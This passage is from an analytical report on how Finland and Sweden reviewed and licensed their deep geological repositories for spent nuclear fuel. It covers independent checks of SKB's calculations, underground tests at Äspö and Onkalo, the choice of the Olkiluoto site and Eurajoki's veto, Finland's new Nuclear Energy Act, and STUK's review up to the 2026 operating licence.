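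A discrepancy of a factor of five would not change SKB's conclusion, because the peak dose in SR-Site's central corrosion case was only about one-eightieth of the dose that corresponds to the Swedish risk limit. A more serious weakness is that both studies took SKB's data and groundwater modelling largely as given. They could show that SKB had calculated correctly from its inputs, but any error in those inputs would have carried over into their own calculations.

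In *Independent evaluation of the number of critical canister positions*, Geier (2014) checked one of those inputs, the number of canisters that an earthquake could break because they lie in the path of a large fracture. SKB's rejection rules should exclude most of these positions, but a large fracture may not be clearly visible in the tunnel. SKB had estimated how many canisters would remain in such positions and used that number to calculate the risk from earthquakes.

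Geier used SKB's three statistical models of the rock to generate fractures, laid the planned tunnels through them, and placed canisters one after another according to SKB's rules. Geier then counted the canisters still crossed by a fracture large enough to slip five centimetres. The count was 2.5 to 14 times higher than SKB's, depending on the fracture model. Geier's tunnels were shorter on average, but this explained only a small part of the difference. SKB's figures for one major fault zone also looked abnormally low compared with its figures for the others, and Geier recommended a closer look at the mathematics.

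The study did support SKB's argument that builders could avoid many of the dangerous positions by combining observations from several tunnels. Most of these positions were near the ends of tunnels, where the same fracture would often be visible in a neighbouring tunnel.

The discrepancy probably does not threaten the overall result. SR-Site gave a peak average dose from earthquakes of 0.15 microsieverts a year. If the dose rises in proportion to the number of canisters at risk, multiplying it by 14 gives 2.1 microsieverts, or 15 per cent of the dose at the limit. But the discrepancy is still large, and a reviewer who only read the report would have had little reason to doubt SKB's number, which came from its own fracture models.

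SSM found that, overall, its calculations agreed reasonably well with SKB's. Sonnerfelt and Bratt told the court that in some cases the calculations agreed only after SKB had supplied more information. They also listed work still to be done, including better methods for rejecting unsuitable deposition holes and further analysis of earthquakes connected with future ice sheets.

### Can a regulator get too close?

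Heinonen recommends settling the main safety questions before the application, so that there are "no surprises". This saves everyone time, and correcting a design on paper is much cheaper than correcting it after excavation. But if STUK points out what is missing from a draft and Posiva adds it, STUK later has to judge a document that it helped to shape. To reject it, STUK might have to admit that its own advice had been incomplete. The same applies to its core group of experts, who had commented on Posiva's reports for a decade or more.

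STUK developed its requirements in steps alongside the project because nobody had enough experience to write detailed ones at the start. That was sensible, but a regulator that writes rules while one design is being developed may end up with rules that suit that design.

STUK knows about the risk. Heinonen ends the presentation by asking how closely a regulator should work with an applicant, and where the line is between understanding a project well and taking responsibility for it. Heinonen does not answer these questions, but notes that people often debate the regulator's independence.

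Some evidence suggests that familiarity did not make the Finnish reviewers timid. STUK refused to start a detailed review of some documents, and the core group's criticism was blunt. But the group thought Posiva could deal with most of the problems after the licence, although it wanted some clarification of the limits on water inflow before then. This could be because the early dialogue had removed the serious faults or because the reviewers had gradually come to accept the design, and the outcome alone does not show which.

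Once SKB had applied, SSM kept more distance from the company. It put its questions in writing and published them with SKB's answers. It held direct meetings when written answers were not enough, and kept notes. It also had to change how it hired experts. Before the application it could approach the person it wanted, but procurement law required open competition for a formal review. SSM chose on competence and price, applied strict rules on impartiality, and usually had three suppliers competing for each assignment. This brought in people who had never worked for it.

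The formality had drawbacks. Strömberg and Dverstorp report that procurement slowed the review, fixed deadlines could exclude highly qualified people, and SSM had less contact with its own experts about technical details. STUK gave the Finnish government its opinion in just over two years, while SSM took almost seven, until January 2018, although it was also waiting for SKB's answers and consulting other bodies.

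SSM also let SKB check its draft reports for factual errors, as the NEA does. Most of the surviving comments are about facts or terminology. But where SSM had written that SKB "concedes" a point about its scenarios, SKB's *Faktagranskning av SSMs GLS rapport* suggested "judges" instead. The change may well have been fair, but it would also have made SKB sound less defensive.

In both countries, the nuclear industry pays for this supervision through fees, but the regulators choose and hire the experts. STUK also invites foreign regulators to examine how well it does its job.

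These safeguards can do little about the shortage of experts. Joel Geier, who found the discrepancy in SKB's earthquake figures, also belonged to STUK's core group. So did Adrian Bath and Ove Stephansson, who both reviewed parts of SR-Site for SSM. The three had earlier compared the two sites for STUK in *Comparison of site descriptive models for Olkiluoto, Finland and Forsmark, Sweden* (2012). Knowing both programmes helps them notice when one company has done something better than the other. But sharing experts makes the Finnish and Swedish reviews less independent than they look, and a mistake these experts have in common could pass through both.

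## What was tested underground before the licences?

SKB and Posiva tested their design underground with full-size copper canisters that held electric heaters or dummy fuel. Most results matched what the companies expected, but the tests exposed a weak backfill and some gaps in the computer models. No canister stayed in the ground for much more than 20 years.

Underground work can measure the rock, show that people can make and install the parts, or record how the parts change after installation. Success at one is only weak evidence about the others, since a machine may, for example, lower a canister perfectly into a hole that later loses its clay.

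### Äspö, away from the repository site

SKB did most of its testing at the Äspö Hard Rock Laboratory near Oskarshamn, more than 300 kilometres south of Forsmark. SKB never planned to bury fuel there, so it could drill and heat the rock without harming a future repository.

Äspö's distance from Forsmark limits what it can show about the rock there. SKB can practise mapping fractures at Äspö and see how blasting damages a tunnel wall, but it cannot find out how many fractures will cross the canister positions at Forsmark. Äspö has been more useful for developing equipment. *Resolved and Remaining Issues for KBS-3* (Olsson and Pers, 2014) mentions a prototype of the machine that places the canisters and a robot that stacks backfill blocks.

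SKB ran the Canister Retrieval Test mainly to show that it could take a canister out after the clay had swollen around it. It placed one heated canister in a hole 420 metres down and piped in groundwater to wet the clay faster. A lid held down by nine steel cables stood in for the tunnel backfill. *Canister Retrieval Test* (Kristensson and Börgesson, 2015) reports that SKB switched off the heaters after five years. Workers then removed the clay down to the middle of the canister, used a weak salt solution to turn the rest into slurry, and pumped it away. The installation machinery, run in reverse, lifted the canister out without difficulty.

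The safety case assumes that the clay will swell into the gaps left at installation and even out. After five years much of the unevenness had gone, but some remained, and the clay above the canister was not fully wet. Computer models reproduced the temperatures well and the wetting fairly well, but were least reliable on how the clay swells, pushes and moves. Kristensson and Börgesson report that modellers often had to recalibrate the models for a new situation. That is a problem for a safety case because SKB also has to predict how clay will behave in situations that nobody can measure, such as after some of it has washed away.

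### The Prototype Repository

SKB's most realistic experiment at Äspö was the Prototype Repository, a 64-metre stretch of tunnel 450 metres underground with six heated canisters and natural groundwater. SKB started the inner section, with four canisters, in 2001 and the outer section, with two, in 2003. It planned to open the outer section after about five years to support the licence application and the inner section after about 20 years to support the permit to operate.

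SKB opened the outer section in November 2010, after about seven years. The work took until December 2011 and involved removing a 200-tonne concrete plug, 900 tonnes of backfill and 50 tonnes of buffer. SKB submitted its licence application in March 2011, while this work was under way. It had years of sensor readings by then, but the laboratory work on the samples lasted until the summer of 2013.

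Svemar, Johannesson and colleagues (2016), in *Prototype Repository*, report these main findings from the outer section:

| Finding | Bearing on the safety case |
|---|---|
| Temperatures peaked at the predicted level | Supports the heat calculations used to keep the clay below 100°C |
| The clay's main mineral did not change significantly | Supports the assumption that moderate heat does not spoil the clay |
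| No rock flaked off the walls of the deposition holes | Agrees with the rock models |
| The buffer was only partly wet, in an uneven pattern | The models of the rock need more detail to reproduce the pattern |
| The buffer rose further above the canisters than SKB now allows | The backfill was too soft |
| The clay became more brittle | Too small a change to affect SKB's standard earthquake calculation |
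| Iron in the clay changed chemically | Cause unknown |

Svemar and colleagues conclude that the barriers performed as expected. This is fair for the heat and most of the chemistry, but rather generous about the movement of the clay. A wet buffer swells upwards against the backfill, and if the backfill gives way, the buffer becomes less dense and seals less well. SKB had backfilled with a mixture of 30 per cent bentonite and 70 per cent crushed rock, a type of backfill it had begun to doubt by 2004. The result supported its decision to switch to stiffer blocks of clay.

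None of the six canisters sat under the backfill described in the licence application. A boring machine cut the test tunnel, whereas SKB plans to blast the repository tunnels, which disturbs more of the surrounding rock. Any long experiment risks such mismatches, because the design can change while the test is running.

When SKB checked the pressure sensors it had dug up, it also found that it had been converting their signals with the wrong kind of equation. Without the excavation, it might have gone on comparing its models with inaccurate pressures.

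SKB began retrieving the inner section in January 2023. *Analysis of copper samples from the canister in deposition hole 4* (Meroufel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines six samples from a canister that had been in place for 23 years. The canister's shell was five centimetres thick, the corrosion layer was about 3 micrometres thick, and the deepest pits were about 6 micrometres deep. In earlier field tests, including long-term buffer tests that kept copper in bentonite for up to 20 years, pits were at most 10 micrometres deep. Critics dispute SKB's interpretation of the copper from those buffer tests.

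The measured corrosion is small, but it does not establish that the copper shell would last a million years. If corrosion continued at 6 micrometres every 23 years, it would go through the shell in about 190,000 years. SKB does not expect this, because it attributes the early corrosion to oxygen trapped when the hole was filled, which soon runs out. The million-year claim depends on that explanation and on how much sulphide later reaches the copper.

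The samples gave less clear evidence about sulphide. Meroufel and colleagues rule out corrosion products containing sulphur in their summary, but they call the evidence inconclusive in their conclusions. They also note that their techniques could miss small local deposits. One sample from near the base also contained several times more hydrogen than the unexposed copper when measured by one of two methods, a result they could not explain.

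### Onkalo, at the real site

Posiva began excavating Onkalo in 2004 at Olkiluoto, the site where it intended to bury the fuel. According to *Spent Nuclear Fuel Management and Disposal in Finland* (Palonen, 2016), Posiva did so because, after years of studying the site, its existing methods could provide little essential new information, and because Onkalo would give it access to the same rock, at the same depth, as the planned repository. Posiva used measurements from Onkalo and the experience of excavating it in its 2012 application for a construction licence.

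For the Finnish safety case, this replaced some assumptions about the rock at depth with direct observations, which Äspö could not have provided for Olkiluoto. The observations still needed interpretation, and STUK's outside experts doubted one of the main instruments for measuring inflow.

Posiva also used Onkalo to practise construction. In 2010 it excavated a demonstration tunnel and trial deposition holes to show that it could meet its own requirements for them. In the EU project LUCOEX, it developed machinery for installing the buffer and a method for filling the gap between clay and rock with pellets, and finished with a successful full-scale installation.

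In 2018, three years after receiving the construction licence, Posiva began a full-scale test of the parts together. According to *Posiva's Onkalo® FST (Full-Scale In Situ System Test)*, two heated canisters stand in clay-lined holes 420 metres down, under a tunnel about 50 metres long that Posiva filled with clay and closed with a concrete plug. About 500 sensors record the early changes. Unlike the Prototype Repository, this test uses an all-clay backfill and the actual repository rock.

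Building the full-scale in-situ system test (FISST) supported the assumption that Posiva could install the whole system at Olkiluoto. It takes much longer to find out whether the clay then becomes wet and swells as predicted. *Three-dimensional thermo-hydro-mechanical modelling of the full-scale in-situ system test (FISST)* (2026) describes laboratory tests on the clays used and a model calibrated with the results. This work is useful, but only a comparison with the sensor readings can show whether such a model predicts correctly.

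### The trial run

Posiva began a trial run of the entire disposal process on 30 August 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *Trial run at Finnish repository starts* (2024). Posiva aimed to operate the equipment and systems together for the first time, from packing the canisters to filling the tunnel, without radioactive fuel.

The part of the trial in the encapsulation plant, where workers pack the fuel into canisters, was complete by early March 2025. *Finland Completes Key Trial For World's First Deep Geological Nuclear Waste Repository* (Kraev, 2025) reports that Posiva sealed five canisters, inspected them and moved them 430 metres underground. Posiva (2026) reports four. NEI Magazine reports that Posiva also brought one canister back up to the plant as a retrieval test. Some equipment needed adjusting.

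Posiva had planned to continue its trial run by placing four dummy canisters in a 70-metre tunnel (Dalton, 2024, *Posiva Begins Trial Run At Onkalo Repository For Spent Nuclear Fuel*). Each underground machine first had to pass its own test. In one test, the backfilling system filled almost 12 metres of tunnel. In its April 2026 progress review, Posiva listed only the encapsulation part of the trial run as complete.

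During 2025, STUK had still not received most of the test reports for systems important to safety and could not assess the test runs as a whole, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator on track for repository decision by year-end*. Testing has continued since the government granted the operating licence. In November 2026, Posiva took an empty transport cask to the encapsulation plant and docked it there for the first time. It plans another test with the machine that will move the fuel but has not set a date, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva completes test transport at encapsulation plant* (2026).

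The safety case starts from the assumption that workers will seal and place the canisters as specified. The trial run provides some evidence on this, but five canisters are too few to reveal rare mistakes. If one canister in a hundred had a hidden fault, Posiva would still have a 95 per cent chance of producing five good ones. About 33 of the 3,300 canisters it plans to bury would be faulty. For rare faults, the inspection of every canister matters much more than the trial run.

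### What the tests could not include

None of these experiments reproduced either of the failures that SR-Site could not rule out, corrosion after the clay has eroded and damage from an earthquake. A 20-year test of a few canisters would almost certainly produce neither failure, even if SKB had badly underestimated the risk.

The tests can check some of the assumptions behind SKB's risk calculations, such as how brittle the clay becomes. They also readily expose designs that go wrong early, as the soft backfill did. But the heaters reproduce the warmth of spent fuel without its radiation, and the dummy canisters have nothing in them to leak. A successful installation is therefore evidence that Posiva can install the barriers, but it doesn't show that they will contain the fuel for as long as the safety case claims.

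### Did digging at Olkiluoto gather evidence or build momentum?

Posiva designed Onkalo from the start to become the way into the repository. It had been digging at its chosen site for 11 years when the government granted the construction licence in 2015. The date when construction began depends on whether one counts those years. eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) counts 22 years of construction before the operating licence, which puts the start in 2004. World Nuclear News' *Trial run at Finnish encapsulation plant completed* gives December 2016, about a year after the construction licence.

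The case for digging early is that the application would otherwise have relied much more on boreholes. STUK and its experts could inspect the rock underground before advising the government. A separate laboratory at the same site would have cost more and left more openings to seal. If the excavation of Onkalo had exposed serious problems, Posiva could have learned of them before it built an encapsulation plant or buried any fuel.

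Every metre of tunnel made it more expensive to give up on Olkiluoto, and Posiva was no longer investigating another site. A refusal in 2015 would have left it with an access tunnel to a repository it could not build. Sweden's Stipulation Act had created a similar difficulty by requiring proof when the reactors were almost finished. Before it had an operating licence, Posiva also excavated five disposal tunnels, totalling about 1,700 metres, between May 2021 and July 2022, and later began drilling deposition holes (World Nuclear News, *Drilling of deposition holes starts at Onkalo*). The construction licence allowed this work, but the work added to what would have been wasted if the operating licence had been refused.

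In Sweden, by contrast, SKB has not yet dug into the repository rock at Forsmark. It has less invested underground there as a result, but the government had to license the site before anyone had seen the rock at repository depth from a tunnel.

Digging first was probably the better choice, since Posiva could not have obtained the same evidence from the surface. The work would have tested the site better if Posiva had stated clearly in advance which findings would rule Olkiluoto out, because an unfavourable measurement is much easier to accept when nobody has set the value that counts as a failure. Some of Posiva's requirements for the rock were still too vague to check when STUK's experts reviewed the construction application.

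## How was the Finnish site chosen, and who could refuse it?

Posiva chose Olkiluoto from four sites that had all passed its safety assessment, mainly because the municipality, Eurajoki, was likely to accept a repository and already had reactors. Eurajoki's council, the government and Parliament could each have stopped the project in 2000 or 2001, and STUK could have done so on safety grounds. The council voted before most of the safety evidence existed, and it had no veto over the later licences.

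### From the whole country to four sites

According to Posiva's *Selecting the Site*, Finland originally intended to dispose of its spent fuel abroad and researched a Finnish repository as a precaution. Imatran Voima, which owned the Loviisa reactors and later became part of Fortum, sent fuel to Russia for reprocessing under an agreement that lasted until 1996. TVO, which owned the Olkiluoto reactors, therefore did the early work on a Finnish site.

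In 1983 the government set the end of 2000 as the deadline for choosing a site and studying it well enough to build there if necessary. TVO first screened the whole country for stable bedrock that had little groundwater flow and suitable water chemistry and could be excavated by ordinary means. The Geological Survey of Finland developed the screening method. After talks with local authorities, TVO selected five sites for investigation in 1987, according to NEI Magazine. The investigations included at least ten deep boreholes at each site, some reaching 1,000 metres.

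TVO dropped two of the five sites and continued with Olkiluoto, Romuvaara in Kuhmo and Kivetty in Äänekoski. A 1994 change in the law banned the export of nuclear waste, so the Loviisa fuel needed a Finnish repository too. This led Posiva, which TVO and Imatran Voima founded the following year, to add a fourth candidate, Hästholmen, the island where the Loviisa reactors stand.

Posiva compared the four sites in an environmental impact assessment between 1997 and 1999, supported by the long-term safety assessment TILA-99. According to Palonen, who worked for Posiva, all four met the safety requirements with considerable margins, and TILA-99 gave no objective way to rank them. The assessment may have been too coarse to distinguish between them, as with SKB's three sites in SR 97.

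Posiva did not have to resolve this, because Finnish law required only a suitable site, not the best one in the country. It therefore compared the candidates on infrastructure and social effects. Local acceptance differed more between the candidates than anything else in the social comparison. It was highest in the municipalities that already had reactors, and the strongest resistance came from those that did not. Olkiluoto also had the advantage that its own reactors would produce most of the spent fuel.

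### The decision-in-principle

A major nuclear facility in Finland needs a decision-in-principle before anyone can apply to build it. The government has to judge that the facility is needed, that it can be safe, and that it is in the overall interest of society. According to Palonen, the safety test at this stage is that nobody has found anything to suggest that safety could not be achieved. This test is much easier to meet than the one for a construction licence, which requires a full safety case.

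| Date | Step | Could it stop the project? |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–1999 | Posiva assesses the environmental impact of four sites | No, although the government checked whether the assessment was complete |
| 26 May 1999 | Posiva applies for Olkiluoto alone | |
| January 2000 | STUK states that safety allows a favourable decision | Yes, on safety grounds |
| January 2000 | Eurajoki's council votes 20 to 7 in favour | Yes, for any reason |
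| 21 December 2000 | The government approves the project | Yes |
| 18 May 2001 | Parliament ratifies the decision by 159 votes to 3 | Yes |

The government held hearings on the environmental assessment and then on the application. It also asked ministries and neighbouring municipalities for their opinions, most of which were supportive. Opponents in Eurajoki challenged the council's vote in the administrative court, which delayed the government's decision until the end of the year.

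In law, the government could not override the council's veto. The veto also gave a small number of people a lot of influence. Eurajoki had about 6,000 inhabitants, and Posiva would have needed another site if seven of the 20 councillors in favour had voted against. The neighbouring city of Rauma, with about 40,000 inhabitants, could only comment.

In Parliament, members asked mainly about alternatives, long-term safety, the decisions still to come and whether the fuel would be retrievable. Palonen writes that an overwhelming majority of those who voted in favour were on record against nuclear power, chiefly against new reactors. This is hard to believe, because the same Parliament approved a fifth reactor a year later. But the lopsided vote suggests that many members saw disposal as separate from the question of whether to support nuclear power. The fuel already existed and would remain even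 if they rejected the repository.

### What Posiva knew and what it left for later

By 2000 Posiva had about 15 years of site investigations from the surface, the TILA-99 assessment and a design adopted from Sweden. *Posiva's application for a Decision in Principle* (Ruokola, 2000) presents STUK's statement and preliminary safety appraisal in just 37 pages, with a joint opinion by ten international experts in an appendix. STUK's equivalent publication on the construction licence has 91 pages and is based on a far larger application.

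Nobody had yet seen the rock at repository depth, because Posiva had not started on Onkalo. STUK (2015) wrote in its statement on the construction licence that knowledge of the site had grown significantly since the decision-in-principle. Posiva had concentrated on the bedrock and had done much less work on how to pack and place the canisters. Palonen admits that the company lacked some of the expertise it suddenly needed in 2001, and that nobody had thoroughly tested the long-term performance of KBS-3.

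Leaving this work until later was deliberate and mostly sensible. Onkalo was expensive, and it would have been wasteful to dig at four sites, or at one that the municipality might then reject. The decision-in-principle allowed Posiva to investigate one site properly but not to build a repository there.

The decision also required Posiva to apply for a construction licence within 15 years, and Posiva did so in less than 12. It covered only fuel from the four reactors then running. The government made further decisions to add fuel from a third reactor at Olkiluoto in 2002 and a planned fourth in 2010, and Parliament confirmed both. Because a decision-in-principle required the municipality's consent, Eurajoki could have refused the additional fuel, but it could no longer refuse the repository it had already accepted.

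### Why Eurajoki agreed

Eurajoki's council officially opposed final disposal in the municipality until the mid-1990s, although the reactors had been there since the 1970s.

Several things help explain the change. People in Eurajoki were used to living near a nuclear plant, and the spent fuel was already in storage at Olkiluoto, so a refusal would not have removed it quickly. The municipality collected property tax from the reactors and could expect more from a repository, and Loviisa was a possible rival for that income. In 1999 Posiva also agreed with Eurajoki to rent Vuojoki manor, which the municipality had used as a home for the elderly, and to lend money for a new home.

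The 27-member council could not check the safety case itself, so its consent also depended on trust in STUK. One purpose of STUK's oversight at this stage was to help the host municipality and others judge the project. Palonen lists the competence, credibility and openness of the organisations involved among the main reasons for public support. As a Posiva employee, Palonen had an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible because the council had little other basis for its decision.

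Critics discount the vote because of the same facts. A municipality that gets much of its income from the nuclear industry is unlikely to refuse it, and the agreement over the manor gave the council something to lose just before it voted. Posiva also chose which council would hold the veto. Because Posiva had used local acceptance to select the site, a favourable vote there was almost certain and provided very little information about the rock.

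This criticism is largely right that the vote was a poor test of safety, but it is less convincing as an argument that the veto had no effect. The veto gave Posiva a strong reason to avoid places where people did not want a repository, and it probably had most of its effect before anyone voted. Dependence on the industry also does not make the consent of Eurajoki's residents worthless, since they would bear the local risks and knew more than most Finns about living beside a nuclear site. But their consent shows only that they accepted the project, so the evidence that the site is suitable has to come from other sources.

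### Sweden asked its municipalities later

In Sweden, as in Finland, municipalities that already had nuclear power plants were willing to consent. Two of the eight municipalities that SKB studied, Storuman and Malå in the north, had no reactors. Their residents voted against further work in local referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left. SKB's *Feasibility Studies* (2001) summarises its work in the other six, which included Östhammar and Oskarshamn, both with nuclear power plants. Östhammar agreed to site investigations in December 2001 and Oskarshamn in March 2002.

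These agreements only allowed SKB to investigate. The binding votes came much later, during licensing. Oskarshamn, where SKB will build the plant that packs fuel into canisters, consented in June 2018. Östhammar accepted the repository at Forsmark in October 2020. Swedish law allows the government to override a municipality's refusal of a nuclear waste facility in exceptional cases, so the Swedish veto was legally weaker than the Finnish one.

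The two councils differed more in what they could read before voting. When Östhammar voted, SR-Site was nine years old, the NEA's team had reviewed it, and SSM had recommended approval. Eurajoki voted almost 13 years before Posiva submitted TURVA-2012 and 15 years before STUK gave its opinion on it. Nearly all of the 250 person-years of supervision and assessment that Xinhua reports also came after the vote. The operating licence now runs to the end of 2070, according to Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026), so in January 2000 Eurajoki's councillors relied on a preliminary appraisal to make a decision for the next 70 years, and trusted STUK to find and act on any serious problem later.

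A clear advantage of an early veto is that using it causes less disruption. In 2000 Posiva had three other sites with boreholes and a safety assessment, and it had no tunnels to abandon. By 2020 SKB had spent more than a decade preparing for Forsmark alone. Östhammar had better information than Eurajoki, but its refusal would have been far more disruptive, and it depended on its power plant at least as much as Eurajoki did.

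The obvious remedy would have been a second vote in Eurajoki after STUK had reviewed the construction application. Posiva would have dug Onkalo with less certainty that it could use it, which is a real drawback, but the second vote would have been an informed one. It would also have been broadly in line with the advice of international organisations, which, as Dekker and van Est (2025) note in *Effective and democratic long-term radioactive waste governance*, recommend involving the public early, while options are still open, and then throughout the process. Their comparison of ten European countries finds that the Finnish and Swedish steps are tied mainly to licensing, and they warn that a strategy that works in one country is hard to copy in another.

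### The new Finnish procedure

From 2027, the new Nuclear Energy Act will move the municipality's veto and abolish Parliament's. The Act, as adopted in Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp* (2026), keeps the decision-in-principle for a spent fuel repository, but the government will make it alone and send Parliament a report. If the Act had applied in 2001, Parliament could have debated Olkiluoto but would not have held its vote of 159 to 3.

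The decision will also be more general and will no longer settle the site, so the municipality will have nothing definite to consent to at that stage. Its consent will instead be required before the developer can submit a construction licence application. By then, the developer must also have completed the environmental impact assessment, and STUK must have given its opinion on the site and the basic design.

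| | Olkiluoto, 2000–2001 | New Act |
|---|---|---|
| Municipality's consent | Before the decision-in-principle | Before the construction licence application |
| Environmental impact assessment | Before the decision-in-principle | Before the construction licence application |
| STUK's first formal opinion on a specific site | Before the decision-in-principle | Before the construction licence application |
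| Parliament | Votes | Receives a report |

The government wants to speed up nuclear projects and attract investment, according to World Nuclear News' *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation*. In *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 21/2026 vp* (2026), Parliament's Commerce Committee (Eduskunnan talousvaliokunta) supports the change and argues that developers will have to spend less at the start. It adds that a municipality can also block a facility by refusing to zone land for it, and that Parliament keeps control through the Act.

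Some members disagreed. The record of the debate, Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 64/2026 rd* (2026), includes a proposal to keep STUK's preliminary safety assessment, the municipality's consent and the environmental assessment at the decision-in-principle stage, to protect democratic legitimacy. Kuntaliitto (2025), the association of Finnish municipalities, had suggested requiring consent at both stages whenever the developer already had a site in mind. Parliament did not adopt this compromise.

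A council voting later on a future repository should be better informed than Eurajoki's was. But it will still vote before STUK has reviewed the full construction application, and possibly after the developer has spent years investigating the site. At Olkiluoto, a vote at that stage would have come in 2012, when Posiva had been excavating Onkalo for eight years.

The reform leaves the decision on Olkiluoto in place, but it may matter if Posiva wants to bury more fuel there. The new Act requires an amended licence for any increase in the amount of waste, and the municipality gives an opinion on such amendments. Eurajoki may therefore have less power over additional fuel than it had in 2002 and 2010, unless the expansion counts as building a new facility.

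## How did Finland get from the 2015 construction licence to the 2026 operating licence?

Finland licensed its repository in two stages. At each stage, STUK approved the safety case for that step and listed work that Posiva still had to do. The construction licence came in November 2015, almost three years after Posiva applied. The operating licence took almost five years, largely because Posiva kept changing the plant during the review and STUK kept finding gaps in the documents. The government granted it on 22 October 2026, and a month later Posiva had not yet buried any fuel.

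### TURVA-2012

Posiva applied for the construction licence in December 2012. The supporting safety case, TURVA-2012, is a set of reports on the safety concept, the data and the analyses. Like SKB's SR-Site, it relies on containment first and retardation second.

Posiva first described how it expects the repository and its surroundings to change, then added possible disturbances and variants of that future. From these it picked the most significant cases in which radioactive material escapes, and calculated the releases and resulting doses. In its statement on the application, STUK (2015) reports that the results stayed below the limits in the government's 2008 decree on waste disposal.

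That finding covers only the cases Posiva chose to calculate, so the choice of cases needed as much review as the calculations did. SKB's very low calculated releases for Forsmark are weak evidence about releases at Olkiluoto, which has different rock and groundwater.

The application covered up to 9,000 tonnes of fuel, including fuel from a fourth reactor then planned at Olkiluoto. STUK noted that its assessment would still hold if that reactor were not built, because disposing of less fuel would require less rock.

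### What STUK left open in 2015

The economy ministry asked STUK for its opinion in February 2013 and received it two years later. Posiva delivered the documents in several batches and kept updating them through 2013 and 2014, partly because STUK asked for clarification and partly because Posiva's design had developed further. STUK also inspected Posiva's safety culture, management, resources and skills, as well as Posiva's suppliers.

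STUK concluded that the encapsulation plant and the repository "can be constructed to be safe". It expected radiation exposure after closure to be below the limits "with high probability". It also wrote that studies since 2001 had found nothing that made the Olkiluoto site unfavourable. The decision-in-principle had rested on a similar lack of unfavourable findings, but this is stronger evidence after a decade of tunnelling than after surface investigations alone.

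STUK (2015) was more guarded in a separate review of TURVA-2012. It accepted that Posiva had analysed post-closure safety well enough "for the purposes of the construction licence stage", using methods that were generally up to international standards. But it wanted Posiva to clarify its arguments and reduce the uncertainty about how the barriers would perform.

The two documents left five main issues open:

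| Open issue | Why STUK raised it | When Posiva had to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed design of the plant's systems | Posiva had not yet specified all the requirements | Before building the structures or making the components |
| Installing the canister, buffer and backfill | Posiva and SKB had tested this at Äspö, but the tests in Onkalo had only begun | Before excavating disposal tunnels |
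| Choosing suitable rock | Posiva had not yet proved that its system for classifying rock was reliable | While building the first disposal tunnels |
| Performance of the barriers | Too much uncertainty remained | Between the construction and operating licences |
| The safety case itself | The arguments needed to be clearer and easier to trace | In the operating licence application |

The first two deadlines are well chosen because each falls just before the work that would make a mistake expensive. If Posiva could not install the clay accurately enough, STUK would learn this before Posiva dug the tunnels for it. Posiva followed this order, starting its full-scale test in Onkalo in 2018 and the first disposal tunnels in 2021. Posiva could hardly prove its rock classification without digging some of those tunnels, so STUK let it do both at the same time.

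The last two issues had no clear end point, unlike an installation test, which succeeds or fails. Further research can nearly always reduce the uncertainty about clay and copper a little more, so someone has to decide when to stop. STUK planned to follow Posiva's development programme for the barriers in the meantime, but the main formal test of Posiva's progress would come only after Posiva had decided it was ready to apply for the operating licence.

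### Applying before the plant was finished

After receiving the construction licence, Posiva began building the repository in late 2016 and the encapsulation plant in summer 2019, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Posiva repository clears safety review*. It applied for the operating licence on 30 December 2021, while both were still under construction, and asked for it to run from March 2024 to the end of 2070. In March 2022, STUK was still following up the requirements it had set at the construction licence stage (STUK, 2022).

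STUK started its review in May 2022. World Nuclear News' *Review of Finnish used fuel disposal facility licence begins* reports that STUK considered the material sufficient to start on but told Posiva to supplement it, which STUK called very common in nuclear licensing. STUK expected the application to take "a few years to process", but the ministry asked for an opinion by the end of 2023, about 20 months after the review began. The construction application had taken two years, when there was no plant to inspect. Some of the delay that followed therefore arose only because the timetable was optimistic.

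The ministry moved the deadline three times. In January 2024, STUK asked for another year, saying the work was proceeding "without major problems" but slightly more slowly than it had anticipated (World Nuclear News, *STUK requests extension to repository review deadline*). In late 2024, it needed a further year because, it said, Posiva "has not completed the materials necessary" for a safety assessment (World Nuclear News, *Licensing of Finnish repository further delayed*).

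In December 2025, STUK asked for six more months. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Energy Security Monitor Vol. 1 No. 7* quotes its reasons: deficiencies in the documents, Posiva's changes to the plant, and the extent of the resulting updates. STUK had also found uncertainties in the safety case whose effect on long-term safety still needed analysis. World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review* reports that the ministry agreed to a new deadline of 30 June 2026, provided STUK could meet it. STUK narrowly missed the deadline and was still finalising its assessment at the end of June.

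STUK's January 2025 press release, *Statement on the operating licence for a nuclear waste final disposal facility*, explains why the plant changes took so long. Posiva had to describe even the smallest change in detail, and the effects of each had to be assessed against the case for long-term safety. This slow process is hard to avoid because the choice of backfill alone can affect how well the buffer seals, as SKB found at Äspö.

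According to the press release, STUK also saw scheduling pressure in Posiva's operations and thought it might lead Posiva to go ahead before fully taking the nuclear sector's plans and requirements into account, so it stepped up its supervision. Supervising the test runs also took time. In early 2025, STUK required Posiva to investigate the status of the systems in both parts of the facility.

Posiva wrote in its annual report for 2025 that the processing of its operating licence application had gone "fairly well", apart from "small delays", although STUK had by then asked to move the deadline to two and a half years after the original date.

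Most of the public explanation for the delay comes from STUK, which had an interest in showing that it was not at fault. STUK's work was already running late before it complained about missing material. Even so, it seems clear enough that the main cause was that Posiva applied before it had finished designing and testing what it wanted to operate. This had happened on a smaller scale in 2013 and 2014, when the design also changed during the review.

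Applying early let STUK start on the parts that were ready, and it approved the decommissioning material within the first few months. STUK could also comment on the rest while changes were still fairly easy to make. But it had to review updated versions of material it had already received, and anyone following the case could not easily tell which version of the repository the safety case described.

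### STUK's verdict of August 2026

STUK published its assessment on 4 August 2026 and found "no obstacle" to an operating licence on radiation or nuclear safety grounds, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026). The assessment covered safety during operation, safety after closure, and whether Posiva's organisation was ready to run the facility. STUK had evidently become more confident about the organisation's readiness since it warned about schedule pressure 18 months earlier.

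News coverage of the verdict does not explain how STUK dealt with the uncertainties in the safety case. Further analysis may have shown that their effects were too small to threaten the limits, or STUK may have decided that some of them could be resolved later.

STUK's proposed licence conditions suggest that it still had questions and left at least some work for later. It wanted Posiva to carry out its first periodic safety assessment earlier than it otherwise would have, update the long-term safety case once the disposal system was operating, and supplement certain plans for the disposal solution.

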